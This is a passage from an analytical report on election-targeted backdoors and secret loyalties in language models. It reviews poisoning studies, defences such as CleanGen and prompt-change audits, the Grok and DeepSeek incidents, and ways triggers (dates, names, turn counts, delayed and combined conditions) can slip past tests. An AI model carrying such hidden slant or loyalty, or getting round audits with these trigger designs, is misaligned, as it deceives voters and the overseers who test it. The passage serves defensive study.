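CleanGen works while the model is generating text and does not change its weights. It compares the suspect model with a model the defender trusts. When the suspect model gives a piece of text a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen substitutes the trusted model's choice. *CleanGen* (2024) had already tested this against Virtual Prompt Injection in Alpaca. In Das and colleagues' experiments, it lowered average negativity to 0.13 or 0.14 for every hostile method, and exam scores stayed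 close to 46%.

CleanGen requires the defender to keep two models in memory, which roughly doubles the computing burden. The larger problem is where the trusted model comes from. Das and colleagues used the original Llama 2, from which they had made the backdoored versions, but a defender who has that model could use it instead of the suspect one. In practice, the trusted model would probably come from another developer and differ from the suspect one in many harmless ways, and these experiments don't show how well CleanGen would then work.

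### Slant from poisoned pretraining

All of the attacks above poison fine-tuning data. *Pretraining* is the earlier, much larger stage, in which a model learns from text collected mostly from the web. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison added at that stage survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

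One of their attacks, called *belief manipulation*, tried to make the models prefer one side of a comparison. It used 50 pairs of products, such as two brands of printer, and 50 factual comparisons, for which the attacker always wanted the wrong answer. The researchers used questions held back from training to check whether each model gave the attacker's statement a higher probability than the opposite one. After the chatbot training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, by up to roughly 25 percentage points. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that California was larger than Texas and gave false areas for both.

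Belief manipulation has no trigger beyond the comparison itself, and Zhang and colleagues don't count it as a backdoor. It also had nothing to do with politics, but it shows that a preference can survive ordinary chatbot training even if the attacker has no access to that training. However, 0.1% is a lot of text at this stage, a billion *tokens* (pieces of words) for every trillion in the dataset. The models were also weak, because the researchers had the resources for only about 5% of a full training run. Their largest model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original, according to an earlier version of the paper.

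The same study tested three real backdoors, and their success varied with the difficulty of the payload. A trigger that made the model write gibberish worked almost every time in some models, and poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough for it to survive. A trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests failed because the models couldn't reliably produce coherent answers to such requests even before safety training. Political persuasion also requires coherent answers to unpredictable questions, so the success of the gibberish backdoor is weak evidence that a persuasion backdoor would work.

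*Layer of Truth* (2025) examined how a model's factual beliefs change when it continues pretraining on poisoned text. The beliefs tended to change abruptly rather than gradually, and beliefs about well-known concrete facts shifted more than those about specialized or time-specific ones. If that pattern holds more widely, a developer who checks a model only occasionally during training might see no warning before a belief changes.

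### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are more susceptible to slant, so the small size of the models in these experiments is not reassuring. When Yan and colleagues repeated the Biden experiment with a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, negative answers rose from 33.0% in a model with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% in one with 65 billion.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, 0.5% to 2% of which were hostile answers about Biden. Larger models generally learned more of the hostility, although Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the slanted version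 of GPT-4o mini but not the other two.

Bowen and colleagues also tried to teach the models a trigger based on the year, with insecure code as the payload. Most of the GPT models didn't learn it, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. The comparison isn't clean because the payloads differed, but it suggests that an attacker who can slant a model on a topic can't necessarily make the slant depend on the date. None of the experiments in this section combined a political slant with a date or any other sign that an election was near.

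*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from that year on newer models. The researchers gave models including GPT-4.1 a preference for targets such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and in a conditional version made mentions of Reagan increase a preference for Catholicism. This is further evidence that a model can learn to favour a target as well as to be hostile to one. However, the researchers mainly tested the models by asking them to name a favourite, and a model that names Reagan as its favourite president won't necessarily argue well for his policies. They also didn't replicate Das and colleagues' experiments, so it remains uncertain how those results would change in a current chatbot.

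### From slanted answers to voters

Almost all of these results depend on one language model judging another. Das and colleagues warn that such judges can be biased, for example towards longer answers, and recommend checking the scores against human ratings. Their judge also rated the negativity of the whole answer, not its attitude to the topic. An answer that condemned unfair attacks on Biden might therefore score as negative. The scores could also miss a calm answer that left out his main achievements, which is closer to what a careful attacker would want.

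The experiments also judged only single answers. Voters can ask follow-up questions, challenge claims or request sources, and many current chatbots search the web before they reply. A slant might build up over a long conversation, or it might become obvious when the voter asks the chatbot to defend it. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested these possibilities.

No voters took part in any of these studies. In the running example, B wins if slightly more than 50,000 of A's voters switch to B. A model that gives negative answers about A 45% of the time might change that many votes or almost none, depending on how many people ask about A, how many of them are undecided, and how much they trust the answer.

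## How does a backdoor differ from simply deploying a biased model?

A company that wants its chatbot to favour candidate B doesn't need a trigger. It could train the model to favour B all year round, or tell it to in the system prompt, and a voter who asked about hospitals in autumn might read the same slanted answer that a backdoored model would give. The two models would behave differently in other conversations, which affects who can find the slant, prove where it came from and remove it.

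In the running example, B's supporters inside the company could produce that answer in five ways. They could make the model favour B's side of politics on every subject, or only on one, such as A's record. They could leave the model unchanged and hide an instruction in the system prompt. They could install a backdoor whose trigger first appears in autumn. Or they could give the model a broad secret loyalty, so that it looks for chances to help B in any conversation and decides for itself how to use them.

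| Case | When the slant appears | Who can see it | Evidence it leaves | How to undo it | What it shows about intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased everywhere | In political answers all year | Anyone who compares answers | A large body of slanted answers | Retrain or replace the model | Little, since ordinary training can cause it |
| Biased on one topic | Whenever the topic comes up | Anyone who asks about the topic | Unequal answers about comparable people or issues | Fine-tune on balanced examples, or replace the model | Little without training records |
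| Hidden instruction in the system prompt | From the edit until someone reverses it | Staff with access, and outsiders if the prompt leaks | The text, and usually a log of the edit | Delete the text | A lot, because someone wrote it, though perhaps not who or why |
| Triggered backdoor | Only when the trigger is present | Someone who tries the trigger, or who inspects the training data or weights | Different answers with and without the trigger, and perhaps poisoned examples | Retrain, with no guarantee of success, or replace the model | A lot if investigators find how it got there, but little from the answers alone |
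| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees a chance to help its principal | Perhaps nobody who reads only a few answers | Favours to one principal across many subjects | Retrain, with no guarantee of success, or replace the model | A concealed, consistent pattern is suggestive, but proof needs training records |

### Bias that nobody hid, and perhaps nobody planned

A slant that is always present is the easiest to check. xAI's language model writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Grokipedia and Wikipedia describe the governor of Ohio signing an abortion law in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence calls him "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier for political text gave a probability of more than 99.9999% that the author of that sentence supports conservatives,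 compared with 0.0005% for Wikipedia's. These figures are too extreme to take literally for a single sentence, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

It is harder to establish why a model is slanted than to show that it is. The same paper examines whether the differences come from favouritism towards a party, a general amplification of ideology or the politics of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Any of the three could produce a sentence like the one about the governor.

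Whether a model is "biased everywhere" depends on how one measures bias. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

Timoneda's experiment shows why a slant that depends on a condition isn't necessarily a backdoor. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. The users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. They revealed it through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with users of every political identity, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users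 and to almost nobody else. Grok moved towards conservative users' views but not towards liberal users' views.

If *T*(*x*) in the earlier notation stands for "the user has revealed conservative views", some of these systems fit the two-line definition of a backdoor. But the behaviour has an ordinary explanation. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree with users. Developers also write rules about which political questions to answer. The word "backdoor" implies something the formula leaves out, that someone installed the condition deliberately, and a model's answers alone can't establish this.

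### Two dimensions of secret loyalty

Backdoors and broad loyalties differ in when the model acts and in how far it chooses its own actions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., ICML 2026) treats these as two separate dimensions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* summarizes the first, *activation breadth*, as running from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a model that continuously assesses its situation. It summarizes the second, *action breadth*, as running from one act fixed in advance to whatever acts the model judges useful.

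A backdoor that prints a fixed phrase in response to a code word has a narrow trigger and a narrow range of actions, while a broad secret loyalty is wide in both. An election-targeted backdoor usually falls between them. Its trigger may be as narrow as a date, but persuasion requires a new answer to each voter's question, so its range of actions is wider than a fixed phrase. That range is still narrower than that of a model that can switch between flattering candidate B, attacking candidate A and discouraging A's supporters from voting.

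The dimensions fit the other three cases less well, because they describe loyalties that someone installed and concealed. By analogy, a model biased everywhere has wide activation but fairly narrow action, since it leans the same way in every political conversation regardless of whether this helps anyone. A model biased on one topic has narrower activation. A system prompt can fall anywhere on these dimensions, because it can contain anything from "never mention this scandal" to "help B win however you can".

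Kwon and colleagues are more concerned with secrecy than with bias. They argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with an open loyalty, such as one stated in a company's published rules for a model. A secret loyalty is meant to escape that scrutiny, so they want technical methods for finding it. By this reasoning, a chatbot that openly campaigned for B could do a lot of harm, but people would not need a new method to detect it.

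### Is a loyalty harder to train than a fixed response?

Researchers disagree about how much harder it is to train a model to serve a principal than to train it to give a fixed response to a trigger. Those who expect a large difference point out that a fixed response requires only one association, while a loyal model has to recognize what would help the principal in situations its training examples never covered and be disposed to act on that.

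The opposing argument is that a large model already has most of the necessary abilities. Its training data covers well-known politicians and their goals, along with many examples of people pushing an agenda while trying to look impartial. One sentence in a prompt can make it play such a person, so training may only have to connect that ability to a cue. The model described earlier that took on Hitler's persona after 90 biographical answers supports this view. The usual reply is that imitating a famous person in one odd format is far from pursuing someone's interests strategically.

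*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* provides the most direct evidence. Lamerton and Roger trained both kinds of behaviour. Their fixed-response backdoor, which produced a set sentence about a politician, reached a 100% activation rate within the first thousand training examples. Its misfire rate rose to 21%, then fell to 1% with more training. The loyalty, which encouraged extreme acts on the politician's behalf, took about 60,000 examples to reach an activation rate of roughly 70%.

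Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the payload. Complexity is probably part of the reason, but the two tasks differed in other ways. The loyal model had to detect whether a user held extreme views, while the other model only had to detect a fixed phrase. The loyal model's payload also conflicted with the original model's safety training, whereas the other model's payload was a harmless sentence of affection. Model size made almost no difference, with activation rates between 69.5% and 70% for models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. This counts against the view that a model's existing knowledge makes loyalty easy, unless even the smallest model already contained enough information about the politician.

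A model can also become loyal to the wrong people. In one version of Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the training data contained no examples of when to hold back, and the model acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for politicians politically similar to the intended one. A model meant to help B might therefore help B's allies too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model loyal to Kim Jong Un that instead teaches it to support authoritarian governments generally. But its author doubts that such errors will be much of an obstacle, because the main versions in the experiment almost never acted for the wrong politician. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports that further training gave the smallest of these models a wider range of harmful actions while making it more selective,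 though the result covers only one model and one politician.

None of these experiments produced a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation, so the dispute over broad loyalty remains open. That dispute matters less for an election-targeted backdoor, which needs only a one-sentence payload like those in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

### What Grok's system prompts show about intent

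The best public record of political instructions in a system prompt concerns Grok. In February 2025, users found that an instruction had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Of these incidents, this one is the closest to a hidden loyalty because the instruction served two identifiable people. Its wording shows that someone wanted to protect them, but not whether either man knew about it.

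On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes users who got these answers when they asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 in the morning. It admitted that the person had got around its review process but didn't say who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The edit was deliberate, but nothing public establishes its purpose. Unlike a competent backdoor, it exposed its payload in conversations about dogs and baseball, and a reporter documented it the same day.

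xAI was more open about its changes in July, publishing instructions for Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The New York Times then put 41 political questions to Grok using the prompts that xAI had supplied at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* recounts. By keeping the questions the same and changing the prompt, reporters could attribute differences in the answers to the instructions.

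By July 11, the updates to Grok's prompts had moved more than half of its answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these prompts was much more neutral. The prompts clearly changed Grok's politics, but nobody had precise control over the result.

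Musk's statements provide evidence of intent that investigators would rarely have. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (WUSF, 2025). This is good evidence that Grok's owner wanted particular answers changed, but not that he planned to influence an election. Because he announced the change publicly, it was not a secret loyalty either.

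### Conditional behaviour without a known culprit

Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's views looked more like a backdoor than any of the prompt changes did, because controversial questions triggered it and it favoured an identifiable person's opinions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches before answers on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

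Several details suggest that the behavior wasn't installed deliberately. The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated to users, didn't mention Musk's views. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and compared the arguments on both sides. In another user's test, it looked for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". xAI later gave much the same explanation that Willison had already reached. The company added an instruction to reason independently and said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

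Users who opened the model's displayed reasoning could also see the searches, which would be odd if someone had meant to hide the model's loyalty. But the explanation comes from xAI, which has an obvious interest in it and at the time had not published a technical account of how it trained the model. The public evidence suggests the behaviour was an accident but doesn't prove it.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes conditional behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, all irrelevant to the tasks. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the description contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of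 the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most dramatic figures. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description. By a rough calculation, even if none of the other 120 descriptions had any effect, the worst of them would probably reach about 25% by chance. The Tibet figure is therefore less striking than it looks in isolation, although CrowdStrike found significant effects for several descriptions.

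The refusals are a clearer case. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole task in its visible reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals had to come from the weights.

A condition stored in the weights doesn't show that someone intended the behavior it triggers. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its programming. If so, the insecure code was an accidental effect of deliberate political training.

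### Is a backdoor worth the trouble?

The Grok record suggests that anyone who controls a running chatbot doesn't need a backdoor. The operator could let the model pass its tests in spring, edit the prompt in September and restore it after the vote, or could replace the tested model with a slanted one. Either method avoids the work of training a reliable trigger and the risk that the trigger will activate early. The operator can also adjust the slant if the campaign changes unexpectedly.

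The main objection is that logs record prompt changes and users can extract the prompts. Even if a prompt never leaks, its effects can still show in the answers. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that needs no access to the model's internals. An auditor asks the same questions several times on two dates, and software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor measures the average distance between the two sets, then shuffles the answers between the dates many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

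In one experiment, the altered prompts instructed three models to let belief in a conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it, and the auditors asked only general political questions. The test missed one of 186 altered prompts. With Grok 4's real system prompt, it flagged all 37 changed versions and none of the 13 unchanged ones. However, the test doesn't distinguish propaganda from a harmless edit or an ordinary model update. It would also flag a date-activated backdoor, so once the campaign has started, a backdoor has no clear advantage over an altered prompt in evading the test.

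Logs are a weaker deterrent when the people who control them want the slant. After the May incident, the public learned when someone had edited the prompt but not who had done it. Changes to the model itself may be even harder to see. According to The Decoder, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump in tests in April 2025, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted to liberal users on abortion and the later Grok 4.3 did not. Outsiders can measure such a difference, but Timoneda points out that they usually can't tell which step in a company's process caused it.

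If a company's leaders agree on the plan and run the chatbot themselves, a backdoor gains them little. It is more useful when the attacker has to deceive colleagues. In the insider scenario described at the beginning, a small group might have a chance to alter the weights in spring but be unable to edit the prompt in autumn without other employees noticing. The backdoor would then activate without further action from the group. The insiders would still risk criminal prosecution, which *AI Integrity* (2026) lists as the consequence of getting caught.

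A backdoor also helps an attacker who loses control of the model after release. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't edit their system prompts or replace their copies. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model also writes its own system prompt. DeepSeek-R1's refusals show that conditional political behaviour can remain in the weights when the model runs on a computer its developer doesn't control. An outsider who poisons training data has even fewer options, because they never control the finished chatbot.

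Despite these advantages, an attacker would have to consider how to explain a backdoor if someone discovered it. A company can present a slanted prompt as an editorial decision or one employee's mistake, but training examples that switch on support for B in the last weeks of a campaign would be much harder to explain. A hidden trigger alone is weaker evidence of intent to manipulate, since developers have proposed such triggers to protect models against theft and misuse, as *Retire the "Positive Backdoor" Label* describes.

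### When the trigger is a candidate's name

A backdoored model hardly differs from a biased one if the trigger is A's name. Testers, like voters, then supply the trigger whenever they ask about A. *T*(*x*) equals 1 for some of the company's questions in spring, so the model gives the same hostile answers then as it will in autumn. The model that Yan and colleagues trained against Biden would have looked to a tester like one with a strong bias against him.

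Ordinary tests of even-handedness can therefore expose this kind of backdoor even if no one suspects a hidden trigger. A tester only has to ask matching questions about A and B and collect enough answers to measure the difference.

The company would have to correct the hostile answers whether it called them a bias or a backdoor. Investigators would still need to find out whether someone had caused them on purpose, which would require the training data and a record of who changed it.

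## What could the trigger be, and what must be said about it?

Testers can expose a backdoor tied to a candidate's name because they type the name themselves. Other triggers may be missing from every test but present in millions of voters' conversations, or missing from both. To tell these cases apart, a defender has to ask who puts the trigger into the model's input, whether voters' conversations contain it naturally, whether ordinary tests do, and whether the model receives that information at all. After the attacker has chosen the trigger, candidates may also withdraw, governments may move election dates, and operators may rewrite their prompts.

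| Trigger | Who supplies it? | Natural in voters' conversations? | Present in ordinary tests? | Does the model receive it? | What could break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | The attacker, or someone who inserts it for the attacker | Almost never | Almost never | Yes, once someone inserts it | Little, though the payload can go out of date |
| Topic or name | The voter | Yes | Yes | Yes | The candidate withdraws |
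| Date | Usually the operator | Yes, where the operator supplies it | Only if testers change the date | In some products | The election moves, or the operator removes the date |
| Place or language | The operator for place, the voter for language | Yes | Language often, place rarely | Language always, place only if someone states it | The operator drops the location, or voters use another language |
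| Deployment setting | The operator | Yes, within that product | Only if tests copy the product's real prompt and tools | Yes, through the prompt and tools | The operator rewrites the prompt |
| Condition built up over a conversation | The voter, usually unknowingly | In some longer conversations | Only in long enough tests | Yes, while earlier messages remain in the input | The chat format changes, or the user switches models |
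| Combination | Often several people | Less often than any one part | Rarely | Only if every part arrives | Anything that breaks one part |

### A secret phrase

A secret phrase suits an attacker who is also the user. For example, someone who wants an AI agent to leak a file can type the phrase themselves. But an election backdoor has to persuade voters in their own conversations, and voters won't type a phrase they don't know. In the running example, an attacker could type the phrase from a thousand accounts and get only praise for candidate B that no voter would see. The attacker could publish those answers elsewhere, but that doesn't require a backdoor, since an ordinary chatbot will write a campaign post for anyone who asks.

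A secret phrase can trigger the backdoor for voters only if someone or something puts it into their conversations. An operator could put it in the system prompt, but an operator willing to do that could simply ask for slanted answers there. A web page could contain the phrase and trigger the backdoor when the chatbot reads the page, or voters might repeat the phrase because it is a slogan. Defenders could find the page because it is public, and a slogan popular enough to reach many voters will probably turn up in testers' questions too. A threat model that relies on a secret phrase therefore has to name the person or page that inserts it.

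### A topic or a name

A topic trigger has the widest natural reach. Apart from ordinary testing, the main problem for the attacker is that the topic may stop mattering before the vote. Joe Biden, the target in several of the experiments described earlier, withdrew from the 2024 presidential race in July, less than four months before the election. The model that Yan and colleagues had trained to be negative about him was hardly ever negative about Kamala Harris, who replaced him. A backdoor that specific would have been almost useless by August. A trigger tied to a party would still work if the candidate changed, but it would also activate in conversations about every other contest the party was fighting.

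### A date

A language model has no clock, and its weights are the same in October as in April, so it can respond to the date only if its input reveals it. In a company's own apps, the operator often provides that text. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the company's Claude apps use a system prompt, and another version of that notice gives the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3 システムプロンプト* (2024) contains the prompt for an older model, which has a slot for the date.

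Other businesses use the same models through an *API*, a connection that lets their software send text to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic's updates to its app prompts don't apply to the API. If a business leaves out the date and nothing else in the conversation reveals it, a date trigger has nothing to respond to.

OpenAI, by contrast, appears to give some models the date in a hidden system prompt, even through the API. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, even when his own system prompt didn't include it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, reports the same arrangement for GPT-5.4 in 2026. A date trigger in such a model could affect the customers of every business that used the model, even if the business didn't supply the date.

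During spring testing, the supplied date is a spring date, and an outside tester may not be able to override it by telling the model that it is October. In February 2026, a developer who needed a fixed date for unrelated tests told four models to behave as though it were six days earlier. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* reports that GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models gave the simulated date, while GPT-5 mini kept to the real one, which OpenAI had inserted. The developer put only one simple request to each model. Still, a tester can't assume that a simulated date replaces the real one, and a model that repeats the simulated date may have received both. The company that inserts the date can avoid the problem by changing it.

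News can reveal the date too. Research from 2024 described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that language models can distinguish past events from events after their training. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could tell the two apart with 90% accuracy. The researchers then trained backdoors that activated on headlines from after the training period. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors more effectively than backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Such a trigger would also be badly timed for an election, because recent news appears from the day of release until long after the vote.

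There is little evidence that a date can control political slant, since the year triggers described earlier controlled insecure code.

The attacker also has to choose the date in advance. An early or postponed election, or an unexpected runoff, could fall outside the chosen period, and the company may have replaced the model before the vote. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a system prompt dated 9 November, gives 9 June as the release date of Claude Fable 5 and lists Fable 5.2 among the most recent models. By November, a backdoor in the June model could have affected only people still using that version, unless it had carried over to the model's successors.

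### Place, language and deployment setting

An attacker interested in one region might want the backdoor to activate only there. To study backdoor removal, Huang and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with backdoors triggered by cities, ranges of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. The researchers report activation rates of about 100% and misfire rates of 0%. The largest of their three sets of ordinary tasks contained 40 tasks, so even with no misfires, the true rate could be about 7%. The payloads were acts such as deleting a file or transferring money, which are probably easier to learn than persuasion.

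The place triggers worked because the system prompt in the experiment stated the user's location and network address. A chatbot's servers have the user's network address, but the model receives it only if the operator adds it to the input. The address also may not show where someone votes, for example when they are travelling. The model can identify the language from the request itself, without the operator adding anything, but language is only a rough guide to location. A Spanish-language trigger aimed at voters in one American state would also activate for people in Madrid.

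Testers who know what the system prompt contains can vary the city, language and style systematically. The type of trigger also affected removal in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When the defender's known backdoor used the same type of trigger as the unknown one, the unknown trigger always either stopped working or set off the defender's payload instead of its own.

A *deployment setting* is the product or situation in which the model runs, such as a company's own app, a newspaper's chatbot or a session with web search turned on. The model can recognize it from the system prompt and the available tools. In the DeepSeek-R1 tests discussed earlier, the description of the customer affected how secure the model's code was, which suggests that a model can respond to such details even if nobody intended it to.

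If the trigger is part of the setting in which the model is used, ordinary tests contain it only if they reproduce that setting. Anthropic compared how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in its app and through the API without a system prompt, and found that the model did better with the app's safety instructions. Results from one setting therefore don't automatically apply to another. Anthropic also introduced election-integrity tests that run over several turns, which could reveal a trigger that is a topic or one that needs a short conversation. Reproducing the app's setting is harder for outsiders, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and conversations with web search turned on use other versions.

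### Conditions that build up over a conversation

A trigger can be spread over several messages. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which parts of a trigger, either words or scenarios, appeared in different turns and the payload followed once all the parts had appeared. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the trigger was evidence of extreme views that the user revealed during a conversation. Voters can supply this kind of trigger without knowing it, and a test that asks only one question per conversation may never contain it.

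The trigger can be the number of turns in a conversation. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models to answer normally for eight replies and produce a fixed sentence from the ninth onwards. In conversations like those used for training, the activation rate averaged 98.1% and the misfire rate 0.04%. In two other collections of conversations, the averages were 91.7% and about 1%. One model almost never misfired on the eighth reply even when the preceding text was very long, so it was apparently responding to the number of turns rather than the amount of text.

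The models detected the turn from the markers that chat software places around each message. Replacing only the speaker labels left activation at 86% or higher. Rewriting the whole format cut activation to below 5%, but scores on a general knowledge exam fell by nearly half, whether or not the model had a backdoor. An operator who changed the chat format for other reasons might therefore disable such a trigger, but using the change as a defense would badly hurt the model's performance.

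Real conversations are also less regular than those in the experiment. Claude's users can switch models partway through, and Anthropic may add a reminder to a user's message in a long conversation. Either might interfere with a trigger that depends on conversation structure. A defender would also need to know how many voters reach a ninth reply about politics. Testers can look for such triggers by holding longer conversations, although this leaves less of the testing budget for other cases.

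### Combined and delayed triggers

A combined trigger activates the payload only when several conditions hold at once, such as a date and a region, so a tester who varies them one at a time will miss it. Lu and colleagues added a required word to their conversation-length trigger, and the backdoor still activated 97% of the time on average and misfired about 0.02% of the time. Their payload was a fixed sentence, and the results for political slant are much weaker. The Composite Backdoor Attack, one of the methods Das and colleagues compared, requires several words in different parts of the prompt and produced only a small slant.

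A *delayed trigger* activates the payload only after a further condition is met, such as a set number of earlier encounters with the trigger. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical financial chatbot that answers questions about a company's shares sensibly thousands of times, then starts recommending the shares once the number of encounters reaches a preset count. They argue that a delay would make common words usable as triggers. Without a delay, a backdoor that responded to an everyday word would disrupt so many ordinary answers that people would quickly notice.

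In the experiments, the payload almost never appeared before the 500th trigger, although it activated early a few times after the 400th. After the delay, the activation rate was about 99%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within one percentage point of a clean model's.

The models in these experiments were very different from an election chatbot. They were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, that assigned labels to text, and the payload was a wrong label. The tests used rare strings of letters, so they didn't show that common words would work. An ordinary chatbot's weights don't change as it answers questions, so they can't keep a count across conversations. Ding and colleagues added a separate counting mechanism to the model, and they acknowledge that careful manual inspection might find it. The count returned to zero whenever someone reloaded the model.

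Counting triggering questions is a poor way to time a backdoor to an election. A threshold of 500 takes 100 days to reach at five questions a day and 50 days at ten, so the payload might arrive months early or after the vote. A popular chatbot also runs as many copies on different machines, and each copy would presumably keep its own count and activate at a different time.

### Reach and exposure

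A broad trigger reaches more voters, but a narrow one gives defenders fewer chances to see the payload. Misfires complicate this trade-off. If *N* political conversations lack the trigger and the misfire rate is *m*, the expected number of stray outputs is *N* × *m*. Suppose the chatbot in the running example has 50 million such conversations between its release and the vote. A misfire rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 500 stray outputs, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 50,000.

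Whether this exposes the backdoor depends on the payload. If one reader in a hundred recognized and reported a stray output, the lower rate would lead to about five reports and the higher rate to about 500. Readers might recognize and report a false voting deadline that often, but they would be much less likely to report an unusually warm description of candidate B, since a normal model sometimes produces one too.

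The experiments do not come close to establishing a misfire rate as low as 1 in 100,000. A tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a misfire to support that figure with 95% confidence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested each of its three main models on 200 conversations that resembled the trigger without meeting it, and three to five misfired per model. The researchers chose these near misses to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower. Counting only one reply per conversation, Lu and colleagues' rate of 0.04% would mean 20,000 stray outputs in 50 million conversations, and their rate of about 1% on unfamiliar conversations would mean about 500,000.

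Misfires can also cluster in ways that an average doesn't show. Microsoft found that partial triggers often activate a backdoor. This suggests that a date trigger might misfire mainly in the weeks before its intended start, when reporters would already be asking chatbots about the campaign.

A narrower trigger reaches far fewer voters. Suppose that 3 million of the 10 million voters ask the chatbot about the election. Half of them do so in the last four weeks, a tenth live in a region the attacker has chosen, and one in twenty continues past the eighth reply. If these shares, which I invented for illustration, are independent, a trigger that requires all three conditions would reach only 7,500 voters.

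| Trigger | Voters reached if activation is perfect |
|---|---|
| Any question about the election | 3,000,000 |
| A question in the last four weeks | 1,500,000 |
| A question in the last four weeks, in the chosen region | 150,000 |
| The same, but only after the eighth reply | 7,500 |

An activation rate of 70% would reduce the 150,000 to 105,000. Candidate B needs slightly more than 50,000 of A's voters to switch, so the narrowest trigger could not change the result even if everyone it reached switched. Regional targeting makes more sense in an electoral system where a few closely divided regions decide the outcome.

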